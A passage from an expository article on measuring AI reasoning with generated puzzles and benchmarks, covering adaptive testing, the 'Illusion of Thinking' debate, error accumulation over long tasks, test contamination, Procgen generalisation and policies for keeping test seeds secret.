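Two agents can share a 50% point and differ in how reliably they solve easier items, so a tester who cares about reliability should also report the setting at which success falls to, say, 95%. A 50% point of 9 rather than 6 doesn't make B "50% better", because the steps between settings may be unequal. If an agent still solves most items at the top setting, the tester knows only that its 50% point is above that setting. Success also has to fall steadily as the setting rises, or the curve can cross 50% more than once.

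### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive test, the next item depends on the last result. The simplest version moves up one setting after a success and down one after a failure. An agent that starts at setting 4 and solves its first two items moves to 5 and then 6. If it fails there, it returns to 5. The test stays near the setting where the agent solves half the items, because the agent solves most items at easier settings and fails most at harder ones. More elaborate versions re-estimate the agent's ability after every answer and choose the most informative item next.

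An item is most informative when its result is hard to predict. In the item response model, the information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. For a given a, this is largest at P = 0.5. An item that the agent solves 99 percent of the time gives only about 4 percent as much information as one it solves half the time.

Choosing items near a system's 50% point can greatly reduce the number needed. The standard error of the estimated 50% point is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so locating A's 50% point with a standard error of a quarter of a setting takes total information of about 16. Each item at setting 6 contributes 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625, so 29 items are enough. A test that spreads its items evenly over the twelve settings needs about 128, and one confined to settings 1 to 4 needs about 480. Locating B's 50% point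 equally precisely from those four easy settings would take about 40,000 items. An adaptive test needs somewhat more than 29 items for A because it has to find the right region first. All these figures assume that the tester already knows the slope of the curve.

Adaptive tests work well with generators, which can keep producing items near an agent's level when a fixed collection might run out. They depend heavily on correct difficulty labels, because different agents answer different items and their results can be compared only through the labels. They also rely on the agent's ability staying constant. If the agent learns during the test, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time changes while the tester is measuring it.

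### Reasoning Gym's scores in 2025

Stojanovski and colleagues tested language models on an easy and a hard setting of each Reasoning Gym task, without training them on the tasks. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5 percent, DeepSeek-R1 59.5 and Grok 3 Mini 55.1. All three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. General-purpose models did worse: Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3 and Gemma 3 27B 20.3.

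From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 percent on code tasks, 33.8 percent on graphs, 33.1 percent on geometry and 25.6 percent on algorithms. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 61.8, 29.6, 11.8 and 27.9 percent, in the same order. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the easy score. Stojanovski and colleagues call the pattern a "difficulty cliff" and suggest that the models may have learned solution templates instead of robust strategies. However, results from only two settings can't show whether scores drop suddenly or gradually as difficulty rises, and a working difficulty control should produce a large fall anyway.

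These scores are now out of date, and newer models have done well on similar generated puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 percent of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro passed over 70 percent. The study's tasks differ from Reasoning Gym's, so its results don't measure progress since 2025.

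### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argues that reasoning models break down beyond a certain complexity. It tests them on four puzzles whose size can be varied while the rules stay the same.

| Puzzle | Goal | Size | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | n disks | 2^n − 1 moves |
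| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | n pairs | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top ones | n blocks | depends on the arrangement |

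"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with their non-reasoning counterparts, and also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to near zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

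Two further results seemed harder to explain by a lack of effort. When the prompt included an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They concluded overall that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

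### The objections and Apple's answers

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that the reply began as a joke, but that some of the flaws it identified are legitimate concerns.

The clearest flaw was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, so models scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. A routine solvability check would have caught the error. In a revised version, they dropped these sizes, explaining that the puzzle changes when it needs a boat for four. They added that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. The error therefore invalidated the results on the large puzzles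 but not the earlier failures.

Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long for the models to write out. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would limit it to six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Commenters pointed out that models list each move only once. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks. In the corrected reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before this limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

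Apple's data count against this explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 of 1,023. Abbreviating the answer would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it doesn't explain an early illegal move. The token limit did make the largest puzzles impossible, since thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above twelve.

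In Lawsen's most influential test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 each had to write a function that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing its 32,767 moves themselves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using tools to asking for software in an exam on integration by hand. Their answer is reasonable, but it also applies to the original test, because the procedure for solving Hanoi is as well known as the program. The move list therefore mainly tests whether a model can carry out that procedure.

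### How small errors can look like a collapse

A model that knows a procedure can still fail to carry it out because of occasional slips. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all L moves right is p^L. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
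|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required. If results are plotted against the number of disks, a model with 99 percent accuracy per move would seem to fail suddenly at seven or eight disks, even though its error rate per move is constant.

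Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness in how a model picks tokens caused the failures. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out slips, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

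Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the slip explanation with about 200,000 prompts in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could change the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. They shuffled the disks' labels to prevent recall, and gave the models a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew. Because the models could follow the rule without planning, a collapse on this puzzle isn't evidence of a failure to plan.

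A constant, independent error rate did not fit their data well. In their alternative, slightly wrong weights affect every step in a similar way, so the total error grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the answer is wrong once this error passes a threshold. The accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise per step, q is the number of directions an error could plausibly take, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays high for a while and then drops quickly. With r = 0.0001, it would be 98 percent at 50 steps, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200.

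The formula fitted most of the eight tasks tested, but a curve with two free parameters can fit many kinds of decline. A version that treats the errors as uncorrelated fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, until the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. The results support the claim that small errors accumulate more strongly than they support any particular explanation of where those errors come from.

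Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying an algorithm doesn't help, but took this as a sign that models struggle to follow logical steps. The two teams disagree less about the results than about whether reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably also make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves from memory.

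Malek and colleagues found the same pattern in generated tasks that are tedious but easy for people. In one, the model counts how often each word on a short list appears in a passage. With six listed words, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 95 percent of tasks when passages had at least 50 words, but on 35 percent when they had at least 150. OpenAI's o1 scored 95 percent at the 150-word setting, but under 40 percent with three or more listed words and passages of at least 2,000 words. Each setting had 20 samples, so small differences in score mean little. The team attributes the failures partly to accumulated errors, but also to models overlooking details in long texts and guessing instead of doing the full computation.

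### Retests with other set-ups

If slips cause the collapse, splitting the puzzle into short pieces might prevent it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before each new request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks. They often moved disks back and forth without making progress. No single answer was long, so the output limit can't have caused these failures.

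Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had more success with a finer split. Their system makes a separate model call for every move and shows the model only what it needs for that move. It discards malformed answers, then keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

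p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, so the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, is 34 percent. A lead of four raises this to 99 percent. The actual system solved a puzzle of over a million moves without an error, using relatively small models without extended reasoning. This shows that models can execute a very long procedure under the right harness, but it doesn't show that they can work out how to divide it up, because the researchers defined the steps in advance.

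In River Crossing, however, adding pairs did not always make the puzzle harder. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable instances, with ten attempts each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can stay with the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never leaves an actor without their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences of moves work. Because a system can fail at five pairs and succeed at 100, a single 50% point measured in pairs would be meaningless.

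In the April 2026 study, Utsho and colleagues widened the comparison to nine puzzles: Apple's puzzles except Blocks World, plus satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions), letter arithmetic, graph colouring, water jugs, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They tested six models on up to six levels of difficulty. Average success dropped most sharply between levels 3 and 4, but the limits varied widely between models and puzzles. GPT-5 Pro passed every satisfiability level up to the sixth but collapsed on Hanoi at level 4, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level. Four of the six models failed sudoku even at level 1, while all six solved the first two levels of Hanoi, so the same level isn't equally hard across puzzles.

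Utsho and colleagues assume that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually, and take abrupt drops as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But the Hanoi table shows that a constant error rate also produces abrupt drops, and the study itself uses the p^L formula. The study defines the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, a point that nearly every declining curve has. It also counts an answer as a "collapse" if the model doesn't finish within its token budget, which did not grow with the puzzles. The results are useful for showing where six models failed in this set-up, but they don't establish why.

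The verifier could also accept an illegal solution. The rules of Checker Jumping allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the published check tests only whether the space in between is occupied.

### What a larger puzzle measures

These studies show that raising a size parameter can keep a test hard while changing what it measures. A longer Hanoi puzzle requires more accurate copying and a longer answer, but no new idea. *BeyondBench* (2025), another benchmark of generated problems, describes a seven-disk puzzle in which the small model Qwen3-4B went wrong at move 23 and reported that it had finished at move 63. The paper classifies this as a failure to keep track of the disks, but a six-disk solution takes 63 moves, so the model may also have been following a pattern for the wrong size. A score of zero alone would not show where the model went wrong or where it stopped.

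Designers can separate some of these causes by varying length and structure independently, as Raju and Netrapalli did, by recording the first wrong move along with the final result, or by testing whether a change in format helps. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite multiplication problems as products of polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The numbers were the same, so the format had caused many of the earlier errors.

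Tools create the opposite problem. If agents can run code, a program that solves five disks also solves fifteen, so the size parameter no longer distinguishes between agents that can write that program. Banning code keeps the parameter useful but makes the test less informative about agents that can normally run it. Not every tool has this effect. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a fixed set of human-made puzzles, Waugh let models make moves one at a time and check the board for broken rules. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning effort, rose from 20.2 to 56.0 percent on the same 84 puzzles, which still left much room for improvement.

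A generator is also limited to the kinds of difficulty its author built in. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi never makes it a puzzle with incomplete information, and adding pairs to a river-crossing puzzle with a four-seat boat only repeats the same routine more times. An author may discover unexpectedly hard settings, such as five pairs with three seats, but these still follow from the program's existing rules. To test whether an agent can work out unknown rules, the author has to write a generator that hides them.

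## Memorised answers and unseen instances

A model can score highly even on a hard test by recalling memorised answers. The usual defence is to generate the items from a new random seed, because those questions were probably not in the model's training data. How well this works depends on what else was in that data.

### What a fresh seed rules out

Training can prepare a model for a test item in three ways. The data may contain the exact instance and its answer, many other instances from the same generator, or only the solution method, for example in a textbook. In Countdown, a model trained on the numbers 86, 28, 13 and 31 with the target 96 and its solution can repeat the stored answer. A model trained on a million other Countdown puzzles has been exposed to the rules and the usual range of numbers. A model trained only on descriptions of search with backtracking has been exposed to a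 method that works but may never have applied it to Countdown.

A fresh seed rules out only that a model has already seen the exact instance, and only if the generator can produce far more instances than the training data contains. Practice on other instances still helps. In *BeyondBench*, Qwen2.5-7B's score on items from one seed rose from 36 to 57 percent after it was trained on items from another. *BeyondBench* counts this as genuine learning, which is reasonable if the question is whether a model can do the task, but the higher score is weak evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar task.

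Memorising exact problems can greatly raise a model's score on them without helping it solve slightly altered versions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test. Scores changed little with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, every model they tested on the altered versions scored 0.04 percent or less, including those trained on 316 copies.

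Models this small can't solve competition mathematics problems, so their high scores came entirely from memorised answers. A larger model can work out some of the answers, so its score drops less when the problems are changed, and the drop is harder to interpret.

### The collision argument

*BeyondBench* relies on the number of possible instances to protect against memorisation. If a corpus held 10^12 distinct instances out of 10^15 equally likely ones, a fresh draw would match one of them with probability 10^−3. A test of 1,000 items would then contain one match on average, with a 63 percent chance of at least one. But one remembered answer in 1,000 would change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

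The calculation needs the number of distinct instances, which can be much smaller than the number of seeds. A program that prints "heads" or "tails" has only two instances, even with 10^15 seeds. *BeyondBench* counts combinations of parameters and seeds, and infers from their number that two combinations almost never give the same item. This doesn't follow, because many combinations can give the same item. For its satisfiability and N-Queens puzzles (placing n queens so that none attacks another), the paper gives only "more than 10^12", a lower bound no larger than the assumed corpus. N-Queens on an empty board has only nine instances for board sizes 4 to 12, one for each size.

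For the Tower of Hanoi, *BeyondBench* reports more than 10^18 instances, with 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and letters as peg labels. Each disk can start on any of three pegs, and the disks on a peg can stack in only one order, so n disks have 3^n legal positions. The sum for 3 to 12 disks is 797,148. Three different letters can label the pegs in 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^10. The reported number is about 80 million times larger, and varying the target peg as well would only triple the total.

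If a corpus contains N random draws from M equally likely instances, the expected share of instances it covers is about 1 − exp(−N/M). The table applies this to Countdown and the Tower of Hanoi.

| Setting | Possible instances | Share covered by a million draws | Share covered by a trillion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four numbers from 1 to 10 | 57,915 | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Tower of Hanoi, as described above | 1.2 × 10^10 | 0.008% | over 99.99% |
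| Countdown, six numbers from 1 to 100 | 1.45 × 10^12 | under 0.001% | 50% |
| *BeyondBench*'s stated minimum | 10^15 | under 0.001% | 0.1% |

Real corpora are unlikely to hold anywhere near a trillion examples of one puzzle, so the last column is a worst case. But in the small Countdown setting, using a fresh seed does little to prevent overlap even with a training set of ordinary size.

Real data also violates the assumption that all instances are equally likely. Popular puzzles appear on many websites, and some generators favour certain answers. *BeyondBench* acknowledges in an appendix that popularity and duplication make overlap more likely than the uniform calculation suggests.

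Near-duplicates are a further problem. Swapping the digits of a sudoku gives 9! = 362,880 versions of the same puzzle, which *BeyondBench* counts as different instances. These versions prevent word-for-word recall, but a model that recognises the underlying puzzle could still reuse a stored solution.

A direct test supports the narrower claim that the answers aren't available online. Web search raised GPT-5's score on 500 MATH problems from 78.2 to 94.6 percent, but it raised the model's score on *BeyondBench*'s hard tasks by only 0.5 or 1.5 points (the paper gives both figures).

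### Variants of published mathematics problems

Generators can also reveal memorisation of an existing test. Researchers turn published questions into templates, generate variants, and compare a model's scores on the originals and the variants. A higher score on the originals may mean that the model memorised them or that the variants are harder.

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrites 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems as programs. Each program has one function that draws the inputs, one that writes the question and one that computes the answer. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in a random arrangement of the letters in SIXTEEN are not adjacent (the answer is 5/7). The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string that contains two E's. GPT-4 solved the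 original but only one of three variants.

The template can produce a huge number of strings, but the answer is always (n − 2)/n for a string of n letters. Lengths range from 6 to 16, so there are at most eleven different answers. Counting distinct texts would therefore greatly overstate how many different problems the program can make.

Srivastava and colleagues generated three complete sets of variants and counted a problem as solved only if the model answered the original and all three variants correctly. They call the percentage fall from the ordinary score to this stricter one the "reasoning gap", and found gaps of 58 to 80 percent. But this measure would show a gap even without memorisation. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of solving each version of every problem would solve 80 percent of the originals but only 0.8^4 = 41 percent of the sets of four, a gap of 49 percent.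 The team also used simple prompts and expected smaller gaps with better ones.

Repeating an error from the original answer key is stronger evidence of memorisation than giving a correct answer, although a model could make the same mistake independently. One MATH problem asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. Both −2 and 1 are correct, but the key lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched faulty keys on the original problems but not on corrected variants.

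### GSM-Symbolic and the statistical objections

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which builds on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 of the GSM8K test questions into templates, generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds clauses meant to be irrelevant. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

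| Model | 100 original questions | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse on variants of GSM8K questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

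*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, challenges the statistics. A score on 100 questions is imprecise. For example, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0 to 82.1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval around its first score runs from about 80 to 93 percent. When the researchers tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Comparing several model families together gave weak evidence of a general decline.

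Two of these four significant differences, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, could be copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same GSM-Symbolic score, 25.6 percent, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50 and 33 percent on the original questions. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the variants could be harder than the originals. In the published template, the original question has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting three additions right from 86.6 to 82.1 percent. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their significance test, which treats the score on the 100 originals as exact, but accepted that the differences would not be significant under their critics'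 assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. They compared each original with its own variants, which should be more sensitive than treating the two sets as unrelated. Eight models showed significant drops, when about one would be expected by chance in 20 tests. Numbers in the variants were larger overall, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight drops remained significant. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. The only explanation the team found for the drops in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B was reliance on learned patterns.

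One hundred templates are too few to detect a small effect of memorisation, so a non-significant result doesn't rule one out. But the evidence is much too weak for a general conclusion about whether language models reason.

### A hand-written comparison

Templates keep the structure of the original problems, so a model that has memorised the solution steps can still do well on the variants. Newly written problems avoid this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

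The team tried to make GSM1k as difficult as GSM8K. Writers produced 2,108 problems, and a second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded problems on which the answers disagreed, then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

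The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorised some of the questions, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation.

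Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on Zhang and colleagues' new problems but still solved over half of them, so a drop doesn't show that a model was only reciting memorised answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company is unlikely to have removed the old problems from the training data for that model alone. It is more plausible that a strong model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. An equal score on old and new problems therefore doesn't prove that the old ones were absent from the training data.

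### Checks on newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never public, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. Scores fell about as much as in 2024, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant. In a typical rejected clause, three of a player's baskets had counted for two points instead of three, which could well affect the total. On the 117 questions with irrelevant clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

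This suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions. The filter may also have favoured clauses that are easy for language models to ignore. A second filter, by Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the clauses, compared with 12 percent for the first. The two filters often disagreed, but the drop disappeared with either one.

Other checks still find signs that models have memorised tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six leading models on MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, and most lost accuracy as the wording moved further from the original. The study also hid parts of the test items, asked the models to fill them in, and flagged 72.5 percent of the sampled questions as memorised. That figure may be too high, because a knowledgeable model can sometimes guess a missing answer option from the others. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, had the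 highest rate of partial matches for missing options but never reproduced a missing word exactly.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH for four small open models, ranging from 26.3 percent for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8 percent for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. The comparison model, Pythia-1.4B, scored 14.8 percent. The four models all had contamination scores of 0.0 on a version of GSM8K that keeps the original wording but redefines the arithmetic operators. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, a small change removed the signs of memorisation.

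### Procgen and the generalisation gap

Researchers who test language models rarely know exactly what data the models were trained on. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers can choose every training instance. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used this control to measure how much training an agent needs before it can handle new instances.

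Procgen is a suite of 16 simple video games. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps to a coin at the far right while avoiding saws, enemies and chasms. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. A seed determines each instance's layout, object positions, backgrounds and other details. The agent sees a small colour image and chooses one of 15 actions. Each game has an easy and a hard setting, but difficulty varies widely between instances within each setting. The generators don't guarantee that every instance is solvable, though Procgen's developers believe that over 99 percent are.

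The basic experiment trains an agent on a limited set of instances and then tests it on instances it has never played. The generalisation gap is the difference between its training and test scores. To combine games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues convert each average score R to

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent that can't see the screen, and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. For CoinRun on the hard setting, these are 5 and 10. An agent that averages 9 points on its training instances and 7 on unseen ones would get converted scores of 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4.

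Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million actions on a set of 100 to 100,000 instances. In almost every game, agents trained on a few hundred instances did much better on those than on new ones. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a summary by the same team, reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 training instances before they begin to generalise. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 to do equally well on new instances.

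The gap shrank partly because test scores rose. In many games, training scores also rose once the set passed a certain size, even though more instances are harder to memorise. The team attributes this to a varied set acting as an implicit curriculum, presumably because easier instances teach skills that harder ones require. In some games, however, the gap was small only because the agent did badly on both sets.

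A second experiment shows how misleading a fixed set of instances can be. Agents played the same sequence of instances in every episode, moving to the next one after each success and starting over after a failure. This resembles training on classic Atari games, which present nearly the same situations every time. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several instances but rarely got past the twentieth. When the team randomised the sequence, it found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

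Larger networks also did better on new instances when trained on 500 instances per game. A small network of a type common in Atari research almost completely failed to learn.

For routine comparisons, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training instances and 200 million actions on the hard setting, or 200 instances and 25 million actions on the easy one. Each game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor on the hard setting and 3 on the easy one. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition built on Procgen. By 2022, *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* described the easy setting as common practice, with researchers training on the first 200 instances of each game and testing on the full range. The full range includes those 200, but they are too few to affect the average. Procgen was still in use in 2026, when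 Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a new training method on it in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*.

Procgen measures whether practice on some instances carries over to others from the same generator, but it doesn't show whether the agent could learn a different game. Some test instances may also closely resemble training ones, because maze sizes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 and only a few 3 × 3 layouts are possible. The test score doesn't show whether an agent improves with repeated attempts, because it is an average over unseen instances and the standard games require little memory.

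### Choosing and protecting seeds

Testers can keep seeds secret, draw them late, hide the generator or publish a fixed set of items. Each choice gives up something.

| Policy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public generator, secret seeds | Training on the exact test items | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
| Public generator, seeds drawn after the model's release | Training on the exact items, even if earlier seeds leaked | Models from different rounds answer different items |
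| Private generator | Training on the exact items and direct practice with the generator | Outsiders can't check the program for faults |
| Published frozen set | Nothing once the items enter training data | The test becomes less trustworthy with age |

A large number of possible instances doesn't prevent memorisation if the seed is known. The *BeyondBench* software is public, and the paper gives 42 as the standard test seed. A developer can recreate the standard test by running the software with that seed and the same settings.

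Secret seeds also stop being fully secret once someone tests a commercial model, because the tester has to send the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on such data, but they kept back some finished GSM1k problems just in case. If a later model did much better on the problems they sent than on those they kept, a leak would be the likely reason. Detecting that difference requires a large enough reserve of problems.

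Drawing seeds after a model's release removes the need to trust anyone, as long as the model's weights no longer change and nobody could have predicted the seeds. Srivastava and colleagues computed their seeds from the name of the month and the text of the original question. Anyone with their generator could have worked out future tests, so the protection depended on keeping the code private. A number nobody can know beforehand, such as the result of a public lottery, would be safer.

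Using new seeds for each test makes comparisons between models noisier. If two models each answer their own 200 items and both solve half, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5 percentage points. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this error, because an unusually easy or hard item affects both. A tester can rerun older models on each new set, but this costs money, and companies sometimes withdraw old models.

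A private generator offers the broadest protection, but secrecy can hide mistakes. Sileo and colleagues could find the defects in Reasoning Gym because its code was public. The GSM-NoOp questions were not released, so outsiders could not check directly whether the clauses were irrelevant. As a compromise, Srivastava and colleagues planned to keep their generator private but publish three sets of variants every quarter. Outsiders could then inspect the items, but after a year developers would have twelve variants of every problem to train on.

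Benchmark developers can keep test items secret and still allow later scrutiny by promising to publish them. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models scored 95 percent on it. Developers of a generated test can do something similar by publishing the seeds after each round and using new ones for the next. Others can then reproduce the old results exactly, and the published items cannot affect the new results.

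Procgen's seeds do not have to be secret, because researchers train the agents themselves and can publish the training seeds with the results. Someone testing a finished language model usually has no record of the seeds used in its training, so they must rely on test seeds that are secret or new.

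## Training on the generator itself

Even when a test uses a fresh seed, a developer can train a model on millions of other instances from the same public generator, so the model may master the whole family of tasks without seeing a test item. This kind of training is now common. Language-model developers use Reasoning Gym and SynLogic for it, and *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators that supply new visual puzzles during training.

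### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

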